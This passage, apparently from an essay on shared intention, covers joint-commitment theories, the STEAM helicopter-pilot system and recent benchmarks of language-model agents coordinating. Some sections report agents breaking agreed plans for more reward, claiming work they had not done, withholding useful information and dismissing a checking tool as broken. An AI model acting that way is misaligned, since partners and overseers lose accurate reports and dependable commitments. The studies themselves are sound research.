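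- MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇φ) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇φ)): they mutually believe that both want it there.
- UNTIL(MB(x, y, φ) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬φ) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), MB(x, y, WG(x, y, φ) ∧ WG(y, x, φ))): they go on mutually believing that each has at least a weak goal, until they mutually believe that the database has arrived, that it never will, or that q no longer holds.

With a joint goal, the agent that finds the corrupt backup still gives up on moving the database by Friday. Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal ends there too, because one partner has abandoned the move. But the agent now has a new goal of establishing mutual belief that the move is impossible. Levesque and colleagues prove that this new goal lasts until the agent achieves it, provided the agent still believes the move is impossible. If its first message to the programmer bounces, it has to try again.

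| What happens | Individual goal | Joint goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds that the move is impossible | It drops the move and may say nothing | It drops the move and keeps trying until the two mutually believe that the move is impossible |
| The agent finds that the database has already arrived | It stops | It shows her that the database is there |
| The agent suspects that she has given up | It may stop, if its goal depended on hers | It carries on until the matter is settled between them |

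Levesque and colleagues defend the seemingly wasteful behavior in the last row. They argue that the agent can count on its partner to tell it if the work is futile, and that a team would break up if its members quit as soon as they suspected futility. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side's safest choice leaves both worse off.

They also prove that each partner in a joint persistent goal has an individual persistent goal for the whole of φ. So the agent is committed to the whole database arriving, not just to copying its share. It has no separate commitment to its own part, and may refuse to start if it learns that her part is impossible, just as someone lifting one end of a piano should stop if no one can lift the other. A joint *intention* also requires the partners to mutually believe, throughout the action, that they are doing it together. This predicts that people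 will use small signals, such as "ready" and "uh-huh", to maintain that belief.

The definition is stricter than Bratman's persistence interdependence in one way, because the programmer can't end the commitment just by changing her mind. She could do that only if the partners had included her continued wish for the move in q, and she would then have to tell the agent. The definition is also fragile, because there is no joint persistent goal if she privately doubts that the agent shares the goal, even if the agent thinks there is one. And it leaves out how the two will reach the goal. They would still meet the definition if one partner restored the backup while the other copied records by hand, each overwriting the other's work.

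### Intending that a partner succeed

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents SharedPlans, a theory of how agents plan together. In its main example, Kate and Dan plan a dinner for which Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

The theory has two kinds of intention. An agent can *intend to* do something only if the action is its own, and it must then look for a way to do it. It can also *intend that* something be the case, including that somebody else succeed. Kate intends to make the appetizer and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. The second intention doesn't require her to plan his cooking, but it still constrains and guides her.

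Kate's intention about Dan's step constrains her because no agent in the theory may knowingly hold conflicting intentions of either kind. If there is only one lasagna pan and spinach squares need it too, she can't decide on spinach squares. Her general intention that they make dinner would not have ruled this out, since Dan could have made spaghetti instead. In the same way, a coding agent that intended that the programmer be able to keep her fallback could not knowingly adopt a Wednesday switch-off. The filter in the 1988 design compared options with the agent's own plans, and intending-that adds to those plans the partner's ability to carry out hers.

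Intending that something be so guides an agent towards helping. If the agent doesn't believe it is so and sees something it could do about it, it has to consider doing that thing. If Dan is stuck because he has to collect his child, Kate considers collecting the child herself, or phoning a friend who could. An agent also considers help that merely saves effort, provided it would save the agent itself enough effort in getting the group's task done. So Dan chops an extra onion for Kate's mushroom puffs while he is chopping his own. This helpfulness is rather calculating, and Grosz and Kraus mention in a footnote that a more charitable rule would count savings to others.

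A *full* SharedPlan has a complete recipe and someone committed to every step, down to actions simple enough to perform at will. No single member needs to know all of it. Dan has to believe that there is a recipe Kate can use to make the appetizer and that she has chosen one, but he doesn't need to know which. Teams rarely have a full plan before they start work. In a *partial* plan, steps may be missing or unassigned. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without knowing how to make them, as long as she has a way to find out, such as calling her mother. The group also needs a complete plan for filling the gaps. Without this requirement, two people who liked the idea of dinner but had no way of deciding anything would count as having a plan for it.

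Because partners don't know each other's recipes in detail, some clashes go unnoticed. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna contains mushrooms, she may use up all the mushrooms. She could avoid this by working out every way he might cook, or they could tell each other everything. Grosz and Kraus consider both impractical and let designers decide how much the partners should share.

They also distinguish collaborating from contracting out. If Kate and Dan hire someone to refinish the floors of a house they are renovating, they intend that the contractor succeed, but the contractor needn't intend that they succeed in renovating the house. A coding agent that works from a ticket reading "copy the customer records" may be in the contractor's position, however well it does the copying.

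The two theories differ on the corrupt backup. Under a joint persistent goal, the agent must report it. In SharedPlans, the agent reports it because it still intends that they move the database and expects the news to help, perhaps by prompting the programmer to find an older copy. If it drops that intention too, it will tell her only if another intention gives it a reason to. Grosz and Kraus present this as flexibility, observing that some people explain themselves when they drop out and others don't, but a partner who is relying on the agent is worse off under SharedPlans.

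### Changing the plan together

When several agents each keep their own version of a shared plan, one agent can revise its version so that it no longer matches the others. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, add two constraints to prevent this. First, the members' intentions about the group's activity must have the same content. Two people have no shared plan if one intends that they cook today at seven and the other intends that they cook tomorrow at nine. Second, members may update those intentions only in accordance with the group's decisions.

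For a person acting alone, making a decision and updating the intention are practically one event. A group's decision exists outside any member's head, so each member then has to update their own intentions to match it. Grosz and Hunsberger treat this as an obligation. If the group assigns a step to one member, that member has to adopt an intention to do it, and the others have to adopt intentions that the member be able to do it. The group can decide by unanimous consent, by auction or by leaving it to a leader, as long as every member can find out what was decided. Grosz and Hunsberger extend the 1988 design by adding a store for group decisions and the resulting obligations, a component that takes part in making those decisions, and another that updates the agent's intentions afterwards.

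The Wednesday switch-off breaks these rules if the date was still undecided in the joint plan, because the agent had no authority to set it alone. But if the two had agreed that the agent would retire the old server and had left the details to it, the date was the agent's to choose, and only its intention that her part succeed could have kept it from choosing Wednesday.

Grosz and Hunsberger present their model as a way to reconcile Bratman's view with those of theorists such as Searle and Gilbert, because it keeps a group together using ordinary individual intentions. In their design, an obligation is an entry that the program acts on, and Gilbert might not accept that as a real obligation.

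The theories cover different parts of Bratman's account:

| Building block | Joint persistent goal | SharedPlans, with Grosz and Hunsberger's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that we act | Each has the whole outcome as a persistent goal | Each intends that the group do it |
| Interlocking intentions | Each relies on the other's having at least a weak goal | Each intends that the other be able to do their steps |
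| Meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness | Reports of success and failure, but no rule about methods | An agreed recipe, a ban on known clashes, and help |
| Persistence interdependence | Neither is released until the outcome is mutually believed | No one changes the plan alone |
| Out in the open | Mutual belief | Mutual belief |

The match is loosest on interlocking. Kate could intend that Dan be able to make lasagna while caring little whether he cooks willingly, because her intention concerns his ability and not his intention.

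### STEAM and the helicopter pilots

The best-documented attempt to build a program from the joint persistent goal and SharedPlans is STEAM, which Milind Tambe wrote at the University of Southern California. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes failures that occurred before STEAM existed, when Tambe's team was building simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises. The team had written a special rule for each occasion on which the pilots had to coordinate. In one run, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, abandoning the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Each pilot's program represented the pilot's own activities but not which of them were team activities.

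STEAM added *team operators*, which are plans that belong to the whole team or to part of it:

1. The leader broadcasts a request to start the plan, and each member confirms. Normally no one begins until all have confirmed, which stops a single pilot from flying off early.
2. Each member keeps its own copy of a record of what the team mutually believes. A member can end a team plan only by updating this record, so a pilot that sees enemy tanks on the route tells the others that the flight plan is off before anyone evades.
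3. The plan specifies how members' roles combine. Scouting the battle position needs both the scouts and the pilots who wait for them, so if the only scout crashes, the others can infer that the plan has failed.
4. The team then forms a joint intention to repair the plan. Another member or subteam can take over the scouting if nothing critical depends on its present job. If there is no substitute, the company goes home.

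Smaller plans are nested inside larger ones, as in a partial SharedPlan. Tambe needed this structure because, as Nicholas Jennings had observed, team members who share only a goal might pursue it in ways that cancel each other out.

Telling everyone everything would have swamped the pilots' radio, so STEAM estimates whether a message is worth sending. Let τ be the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, C_mt the cost to the team if they act without knowing it, and C_c the cost of the message. If B is the benefit of ending the plan properly, sending the message is worth B − C_c, and staying silent is worth B − τ·C_mt on average. A member therefore communicates when

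τ × C_mt > C_c

Suppose that a message costs 2 and there is a 10 per cent chance that the teammates haven't seen something. If missing it would cost the team 100, the expected loss from silence is 10, so the member reports it. If missing it would cost 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and the member stays quiet. In good visibility the pilots reported tanks but not waypoints, for just this reason. (STEAM itself used only rough values such as "low" and "high".)

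Tambe ran STEAM in two helicopter simulations, with teams of up to 8 and 16, and in simulated robot football with teams of 11. All 283 of its general rules carried over from the first helicopter simulation to the second, with no new rules for coordination. The football team used 110 of them. The simulated pilots took part in about ten training exercises, and the human experts who set their missions reviewed them favourably.

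Tambe also compared three ways of communicating. Cautious teams always sent a message, reckless teams sent one only when the stakes were high, and balanced teams used the full calculation to decide. The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced ones for the same job, and with more than six or seven pilots their simulation could not keep up with real time. In the attack missions, a reckless company got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message the others needed. In one transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but it failed when he changed the scenario so that some helicopters arrived late.

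These results favor the communication rule, but they don't measure what the joint commitments contributed, since all three teams had them. Evidence for the commitments' contribution comes mostly from the project's history. Almost all of the earlier failures disappeared in test runs, though Tambe knew about those failures when he designed the system. Jennings made a more direct comparison in a program for managing electricity transport. Grosz and Kraus report that he ran a version with an explicit model of joint intention against versions without one, and that his results suggest telling the group about failures reduces wasted work.

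### Common knowledge over a channel that loses messages

All of these designs need partners to reach mutual belief, and Levesque and colleagues assume that they always can. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave reason to doubt this assumption in 1990, when they proved that if a channel may lose any message, no exchange of messages over it can create common knowledge.

Suppose the programmer has to stop the old server from taking orders at midnight, and the agent has to point the website at the new one at the same time. If only one of them acts, the shop loses orders, so neither will act without being certain that the other will. The agent writes "midnight tonight". It can't be sure she got the message, so she replies. Now she can't be sure the agent got her reply, so it acknowledges the reply, and so on.

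No cleverer scheme would help. Suppose one worked, and consider the successful exchange in which the fewest messages get through. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so acts either way. Since the scheme never lets one partner act alone, the other must also act even if that message is lost. But then the exchange would have succeeded with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. The only exception is a scheme in which both act without receiving any message, and in that case they didn't need to communicate.

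Theorists have therefore defined weaker states. Halpern and Moses describe one in which everyone comes to know a fact within some short interval of one another, everyone comes to know *that* within the same interval, and so on. A broadcast can produce this state if it is certain to reach everyone within the interval. For channels that lose messages, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with belief above some probability. Suppose the agent's message has a 99 per cent chance of getting through. If it arrives, the programmer is certain that it did, and the agent is 99 per cent confident. After this single message, with no reply, each can be at least 99 per cent confident of the other's confidence, and so on at every level. The agent still runs a 1 per cent risk of switching alone.

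Mutual belief is easier to reach than common knowledge because beliefs can be wrong. Partners who assume that every message arrives will form a mutual belief at once, but will sometimes be mistaken. STEAM works in roughly this way. Its calculation assumes that every sent message arrives and that pilots in the same place can see the same things. When a joint plan starts, the leader repeats the request if it hears no answer in time. Tambe leaves the general problem of uncertain channels for later work.

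A designer can also change the task so that the partners need less agreement. Bădică and colleagues describe an older programming model in which agents work through shared objects, such as a document whose sections an agent can lock. The programmer and the agent could likewise share one control that switches both servers at once, so neither could switch alone.

Halpern and Moses's result counts heavily against any theory that says acting together requires common knowledge, since people obviously do act together over bad phone lines. It counts little against Bratman's account, since his 2022 version no longer requires common knowledge.

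### Do the labels do the work?

By 1997, STEAM's pilots had entries called joint intentions, which the program created, monitored and ended by the rules of a theory of joint intention. The name alone does not show that the pilots shared intentions, because a programmer can call a data structure anything. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and then concluded that their program understood. He suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody was still convinced.

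A functionalist can accept this test. If we replaced every occurrence of "joint intention" in STEAM with a meaningless code, the pilots would fly exactly as before. They would still wait for one another's confirmation, tell one another when the plan had failed, and look for a replacement scout. If we deleted the structures themselves, we would expect pilots to go back to flying home alone. On a functional account, that difference in what the structures do is what matters, and the name was only ever a reminder to the programmers. (Searle has an objection to all programs, however well organised, which renaming can't answer.)

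This reply shows that the case for shared intention in STEAM rests on more than labels, but the program's structures don't do everything a shared intention does. When its pilots disagree, the leader announces a plan and the others conform without bargaining, even if they initially preferred another. A pilot's model of a teammate needs to cover only whether the teammate intends to do its step, and in the helicopter simulation the pilot could often settle this by checking whether the teammate had been shot down. STEAM also leaves out most of the reasoning that Grosz and Kraus derive from intending that a partner succeed, because that reasoning takes a lot of computation. Instead, programmers declare in advance which facts each later step will need.

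The developers also wrote the pilots' plans by hand. When the experts decided that a company should evade enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the developers added one new condition for abandoning the flight plan and wrote the evasive manoeuvres. STEAM handled the coordination without further changes. The coordination code was therefore fairly general, but the plans the pilots held jointly came from people. I would not count the pilots' narrowness itself against them, since someone who can only play duets can still share an intention to play one. A lack of bargaining is more serious, because it leaves the pilots unable to do for themselves one of the things a shared intention is for.

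Language models could supply some of what the pilots lacked, since they can generate plans that nobody wrote in advance and exchange arguments about them in ordinary language. Bădică and colleagues describe two designs that put them inside a BDI program. In NatBDI, developers write plans in a restricted form of English, and a language component checks whether the agent's current beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. If no plan fits, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the action. In ChatBDI, a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions, while the BDI structure keeps the agent's behaviour goal-directed and easier to explain. Both designs, as described, organise a single agent's reasoning, so a joint commitment would have to be added.

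Some researchers make a complaint that resembles McDermott's. They argue that many so-called multi-agent systems built on language models are described in the field's vocabulary but lack the autonomy and social interaction it stood for, partly because developers train the models to answer a user's requests and not to deal with other agents.

Adding the rule about reporting would be fairly easy. The runtime could refuse to close a shared task until the agent had told its partner the outcome and received an acknowledgement. Getting the outcome right would be harder. In STEAM, a pilot announced that a plan was over when one of its beliefs matched a prewritten condition. A language agent would have to judge for itself whether the backup was corrupt or the copy complete, and such agents sometimes report success when the work isn't done. Under a joint persistent goal, a false report does more damage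 than it would if the agent were working alone, because once the programmer believes it too, both are released from the commitment and neither has a reason to check the server.

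## How language-model agents fare when they must agree on a plan and keep it

Tambe's pilots kept to a joint plan because their program let a member end the plan only by updating a record of what the team believed. Language agents usually have no such rule. They agree on a plan by messaging each other in ordinary language, and then each acts on its own. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often the resulting sub-plans mesh.

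### A shared pool and private projects

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game in which two agents buy resources such as wood, stone and gold from the same pool. Each agent has three private projects that need different resources, and it earns points each time it completes one. In each round, each agent can send up to five messages before both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed what the pool holds (an overdraw), both agents earn nothing for the round.

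In one scenario, the pool holds 10 stone. Agent A earns 9 points for every 3 stone. Agent B earns 9 points for 3 stone and 1 wood, or 4 points for 2 stone. With the pool to itself, either agent would buy 9 stone and earn 27 points, but if both order 9, both get nothing. Splitting the stone equally gives A 9 points and B 13. The best joint score is 29, when one agent takes 9 stone and the other earns 2 points from a project that uses gold. If the projects stay the same for four rounds, the agents can take turns and finish with 58 points each, while equal splits would give A 36 and B 52.

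Yao and colleagues measure how far the agents' goals conflict by dividing the best joint score by the sum of what each agent could earn alone. Here that ratio is 29 / 54, or 0.54. They used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0, both agents can earn their maximum in the same round if they choose compatible ways of doing it.

Yao and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since superseded. Each model played with a copy of itself and with each of the others, for 720 four-round games in total. In half of the games, one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, as if a new partner had arrived, and in half of the games, the projects changed every round. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone at the first attempt when it could see both agents' projects, so pairs did not fail because the sums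 were too hard.

### What talking achieved

Yao and colleagues also had pairs of identical models play without messages to find out how much the messages contributed. In the table, joint efficiency is the pair's score as a share of the best joint score.

| Goals | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talking | Rounds overdrawn, silent | Rounds overdrawn, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict (0.5) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
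| Partly compatible (0.8) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| Fully compatible (1.0) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Talking also raised the share of rounds in which the pair reached the best joint score, from 7.5 to 33.0 per cent when their goals conflicted and from 39.7 to 70.2 per cent when their goals were fully compatible. Across all 720 games, which include the mixed pairs, 15.7 per cent of rounds ended in an overdraw.

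So the agents often use conversation to make their sub-plans mesh. They reached the best joint score at least once in 81.7 per cent of games, although this measure is generous, since a game counts even if the other three of its four rounds went badly.

The results from mixed pairs suggest that similar reasoning, which two copies of one model might share, isn't the main reason agents coordinated successfully. When goals conflicted, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached an efficiency of 79.8 per cent together, compared with 63.7 per cent for two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

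### Learning the partner's needs, agreeing, and carrying it out

*When Plans Collide*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a game of the same kind and uses Bratman's theory to divide joint planning into three stages, in which the agents must learn what they need to know about each other, settle on one joint plan, and then act on it. The abstract calls the first stage "mutual responsiveness", a term Bratman uses more broadly to include adjusting to what one has learned. It reports characteristic breakdowns at every stage, and figures from Yao and colleagues give an idea of how common each is.

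**Learning what the partner needs.** Agents volunteered details of their projects in only 55.7 per cent of rounds. To see how much this mattered, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could both see all the projects from the start. Overdraws fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent of rounds, and rounds in which the agents had incompatible ideas about the situation fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent. But the pairs found the best joint plan no more often than before, in 50.0 per cent of rounds compared with 52.9 per cent.

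**Settling on one plan.** The agents need at least three messages to be sure of a good plan: one to describe some projects, one to propose a division and one to confirm it. But when an agent proposed what its partner should take, it typically did so in its first message, before it had learned anything. In first rounds, partners accepted a fifth of these proposals unchanged. Agents also ordered equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint score. In the stone example, an equal split loses 7 of the 29 available points.

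Pairs often stopped looking for a better plan once they had one that worked tolerably well. Of 339 rounds that avoided an overdraw but could have gone better, 29.2 per cent were followed by identical orders. In the pair tested, showing both agents all the projects raised this rate from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent. The agents also rarely took turns. When projects stayed fixed, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time, though not every game called for turns.

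Some agents agreed on a plan and then ordered something else. Yao and colleagues used language models to label the transcripts and found an abandoned commitment in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of overdrawn ones. The agents' private notes show two ways this happened. Sometimes the agent that had proposed the division worked out its order from scratch, without mentioning its proposal. In other cases an agent noticed that it could earn more and broke its commitment. Full information barely changed the rate of abandoned commitments, which went from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

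These labels are only a rough guide. On a sample of 40 rounds, the model's labels for abandoned commitments matched those of human readers fairly well, but far from perfectly. The percentages are also shares of rounds, not of agreements, so they don't measure how often agents break the agreements they make.

A bigger difficulty in reading the results as a test of shared intention is that each agent was instructed to maximise its own reward, and the pair was given no joint goal. An agent that refuses to settle for 2 points while its partner earns 27 may be following its instructions. Those instructions are a weaker explanation for the overdraws, which left both agents with nothing, and for the failures in fully compatible games, where neither agent has to give anything up.

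### Pairs with a common goal

Other experiments remove this difficulty by giving both agents the same goal. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. As a control, a single agent received both incomplete maps, to test whether it could combine them without talking to another agent.

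Almost every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone, including models that solved nearly every maze alone. Performance dropped most for small models trained to imitate larger ones. Many failures began with the description of the maze. In one conversation, an agent gave each square's row before its column, while its partner gave the column first. Neither noticed the mismatch because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which look the same in either order.

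It also mattered who spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. As the second speaker, o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write just the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over, and this substantially improved the result. Bringing o3 in later to help a struggling pair made less difference. The opening message gave a clear system of coordinates, but it couldn't contain the solution because o3 had seen only half the maze.

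Davidson and colleagues modelled their task on studies of people solving mazes together, but did not test any people. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) compare their results with human ones. They gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles, with 100 conversations for each, and took the human success rates from earlier experiments on similar tasks.

| Puzzle | What the pair has to do | GPT-4o pairs | People, in similar tasks |
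|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | One describes abstract shapes and the other picks them out | 34% | 78–96% |
| Grid Coordination | One can place only crosses and the other only circles, to copy a pattern | 73% | about 80–90% |
| Scene Comparison | Each sees a different version of a scene, and they find what is missing | 80% | about 70–85% |
| Map Task | One sees the map and directs the other, who moves | 55% | about 87% |

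The human studies used different materials and formats, so only the large differences mean much. GPT-4o was a very old model by the time Hernandez and Wilson published in November 2026. Hernandez and Wilson also did not give one agent both halves of a puzzle, as Davidson and colleagues did, and some of the failures came from misreading the pictures.

The clearest sign of trouble was an agent's failure to use feedback, which occurred in 78.5 per cent of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 per cent of the successful ones. In one conversation, a checking tool reported that a pattern still had one square wrong, and both agents decided that the tool was broken. Hernandez and Wilson also noticed agents giving up correct views when a partner disagreed. People working together more often stick too closely to their own point of view.

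### Two programmers, one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work much more like the database move. Its 652 tasks are based on real software projects. Two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. At the end, the researchers merge the two versions and run the tests for both features. In the comparison condition, one agent writes both features.

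Across five models, pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than single agents. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the rate of the same models working alone. Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which usually gain from an extra member, but they did not test human pairs on the tasks. In a small trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

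Messages reduced conflicts between the two versions, especially when an agent described its plan in its first message. But they did not significantly raise the success rate, which is surprising given how much talking helped in the resource game. This is probably because an agreement about stone and gold consists of a few numbers, whereas programmers can agree on who edits which lines and still write incompatible code. In one failed task, the agents had divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

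Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do something it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication broke down, for example when a question went unanswered.

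The most common cause resembles the gap Kwon found in smaller models, where a representation of what someone wants does not always affect the reply. Khatua and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them. But an agent working on its own copy of the code can't see its partner's changes, so it has to take the partner's word for them.

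Some pairs coordinated well without instructions on how. They divided the work and both confirmed the division, assigned each other exact ranges of lines, or proposed alternatives and settled on one before starting. Khatua and colleagues conclude from these cases that the ability exists but is unreliable.

### Newer models and better tools

In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published a rerun with GPT-5.5. The rerun added a way for the two agents to share code as they worked. It also tested a structured team, in which one agent leads, both share a task list and a scratchpad for notes, and the leader combines the two features at the end. *Relic* (2026) recalculated the results after removing 183 defective tasks.

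| Arrangement | All 652 tasks | Without the defective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent writes both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Structured team | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two equal partners still do worse than one agent, but the gap is much smaller than it was for GPT-5. Part of the improvement may come from the shared code and other changes to the set-up. Sharing code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32 per cent of the pairs, the agents copied each other's work until both had the same version, often containing only one of the features.

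According to the website, the researchers also tested the team with parts of its setup removed. With everything in place, the team completed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. The first drop could just about be chance, but the second is hard to dismiss as chance. A fixed procedure for sending requests made no useful difference, partly because the leader spent time repeatedly asking its partner to mark finished items as done.

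Training can also help. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models to write plans for other agents that produce code, and the benefit of working together rose steadily during training. Better instructions have had more mixed results. Hernandez and Wilson gave GPT-4o instructions such as to stop after two failures and try another approach, which raised its average success from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. In a small test of the resource game, Yao and colleagues told agents to share their project details first, and pairs reached the best joint plan in 28.8 per cent of rounds, up from 20.7. When they told agents to think about the other party's goals, the figure fell to 16.3 per cent. CollabSim's agents also sometimes did worse when given such advice.

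The strongest results for late-2026 models come from games in which the partners cannot talk. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write programs that could play with unfamiliar partners. A model could improve its program only by having it play alongside a copy of itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. On one layout of a cooking game, players trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 195 with the partner they had trained with and 40 with an unfamiliar one. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 213 and 211, respectively.

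Chirra and colleagues also used Yokai, a cooperative card game. In a version where players can forget cards, human pairs averaged 5.7 points in a small sample of 25 games. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 with partners from other runs, and those written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5.

These models are evidently very good at predicting what an unknown partner will do. But the programs never make an agreement, and they cannot abandon their plan before acting on it, because the plan is the code that runs. The tests therefore do not cover the stage at which the resource game's agents broke their agreements.

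When models choose each move themselves, newer ones don't always coordinate better. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light to tell its partner which. The agents have no agreed code, so the sensible choice is to pay a fee that lets the partner see the animal. Gemini 3 Pro instead treated the light as a natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as a signal for a dog. Giving both agents the same written principles about coordination led them to pay the fee. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 choose this safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

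Larger teams of strong models can work effectively. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for simulated physical tasks, found that average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, but the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. Chirra and colleagues also point to the roughly 10,000 agents that worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. However, a team can achieve this under central direction, so we can't infer from the achievement alone whether any two of the agents held a plan jointly.

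### Competence or performance?

The agents could be breaking agreements in the way a fluent speaker sometimes garbles a sentence. Linguists attribute such slips to performance (how well the speaker uses the language on that occasion) rather than to a lack of competence (knowledge of the language). Or the agents may have no state that holds an agreement in place, and may keep their agreements only when these match what they would have done anyway.

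The controls rule out some explanations. The models in the resource game could find the best plan alone, so they didn't lack the reasoning ability. They also still had the conversation in their prompt when they placed their orders, unlike an agent whose plan has dropped out of its prompt. The failure came between the agreement and the order. A tester could examine that step by repeating the agreement just before the agents order. This would give them no new information, so if they then kept to the agreement, the problem was probably one of performance.

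The success of fairly small aids also suggests that the problem is performance rather than capacity. If a weak model had no capacity for joint planning, one clear opening message from o3 shouldn't help it much. But an aid can do the work in the agent's place. Davidson and colleagues say that o3's message reduces the weaker model's task to following instructions. In the structured coding team, the leader has both features at the end, so the last part of the job is much like working alone.

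The scratchpad is more interesting because the agents still have to write in it, read it and act on what it says. A functional account that counts a plan file as part of an agent can also count the scratchpad as part of the team. On that account, two agents that can only exchange messages lack a component that the structured team has, even if both teams run on the same model. "Missing architecture" fairly describes the pair, though the model itself may be able to use a scratchpad if given one.

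It is less clear how reliably agents must keep to a joint plan for it to count as one. People break agreements too, and without human pairs in the resource game we can't tell whether 17.1 per cent is unusually high. *PieArena* (2026) has a better human comparison, with 167 negotiation sessions from a business school, and reports that leading language agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. It also tests a harness, inspired by Tomasello's work, that tracks the partner's perspective and preferences. But negotiating a good deal doesn't show that an agent will keep to it.

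Some agents may fail to cooperate even when they are able to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could share information without losing anything by it. Several widely used models withheld the information, although they understood the task and did nearly perfectly when the program shared it for them. A small bonus for sharing fixed the problem. Other models lacked skill, and explicit step-by-step procedures helped them. The models that needed a bonus seem to lack Bratman's first building block, since they could help the group succeed but didn't treat its success as a goal.

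This also limits what the successes show. An agent that cares only about its own points has reason to avoid an overdraw, so it will try to fit its orders with its partner's, much as the Stranger on Fifth Avenue avoids bumping into people. In the fully compatible games, two such agents could reach the best joint score in every round. A tester could find out whether an agent also intends its partner's plan to succeed by letting it finish its own projects and then giving it a chance to save its partner's at no loss to itself.

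## Acting together without a shared intention

Two agents that coordinate their orders only to avoid an overdraw lack Bratman's first building block. They may still be acting together, since he claims only that his blocks are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Several philosophers and psychologists think that people often act together with much less. If they are right, an AI system that fails the tests for a shared intention may still be able to act with a partner.

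### Toddlers on a trampoline

Some of psychologists' standard examples of joint action come from research on children. Butterfill lists tidying up toys together, bouncing a block on a large trampoline, and pulling handles in sequence to make a puppet sing. According to Strasser's *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?*, he objected in 2012 that Bratman's account cannot explain simple cooperation between children too young to fully understand other minds. A toddler who has no concept of intention can hardly intend that the block bounce partly through her partner's intention.

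Bratman replies that most of the content can be tacit if the right dispositions lie behind it. This works well for adults, who have the concepts but aren't thinking about them. Whether it works for a toddler depends on which dispositions she has. Suppose she coaxes her partner back when he wanders off, but waits for him when he drops the block by accident. She is responding differently to a change of mind and a mishap, so it seems fair to credit her with some tacit grasp of what he intends. If she would respond to a bored partner in the same way as to a broken spring, it is hard to see what the tacit content would be.

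Bratman can also reply that his claim is modest. Butterfill notes that in 2014 Bratman observed, in effect, that such complex structures are not obviously needed just to distinguish acting together from acting side by side. That leaves open what simpler structures would be enough.

### Lifting a picnic basket

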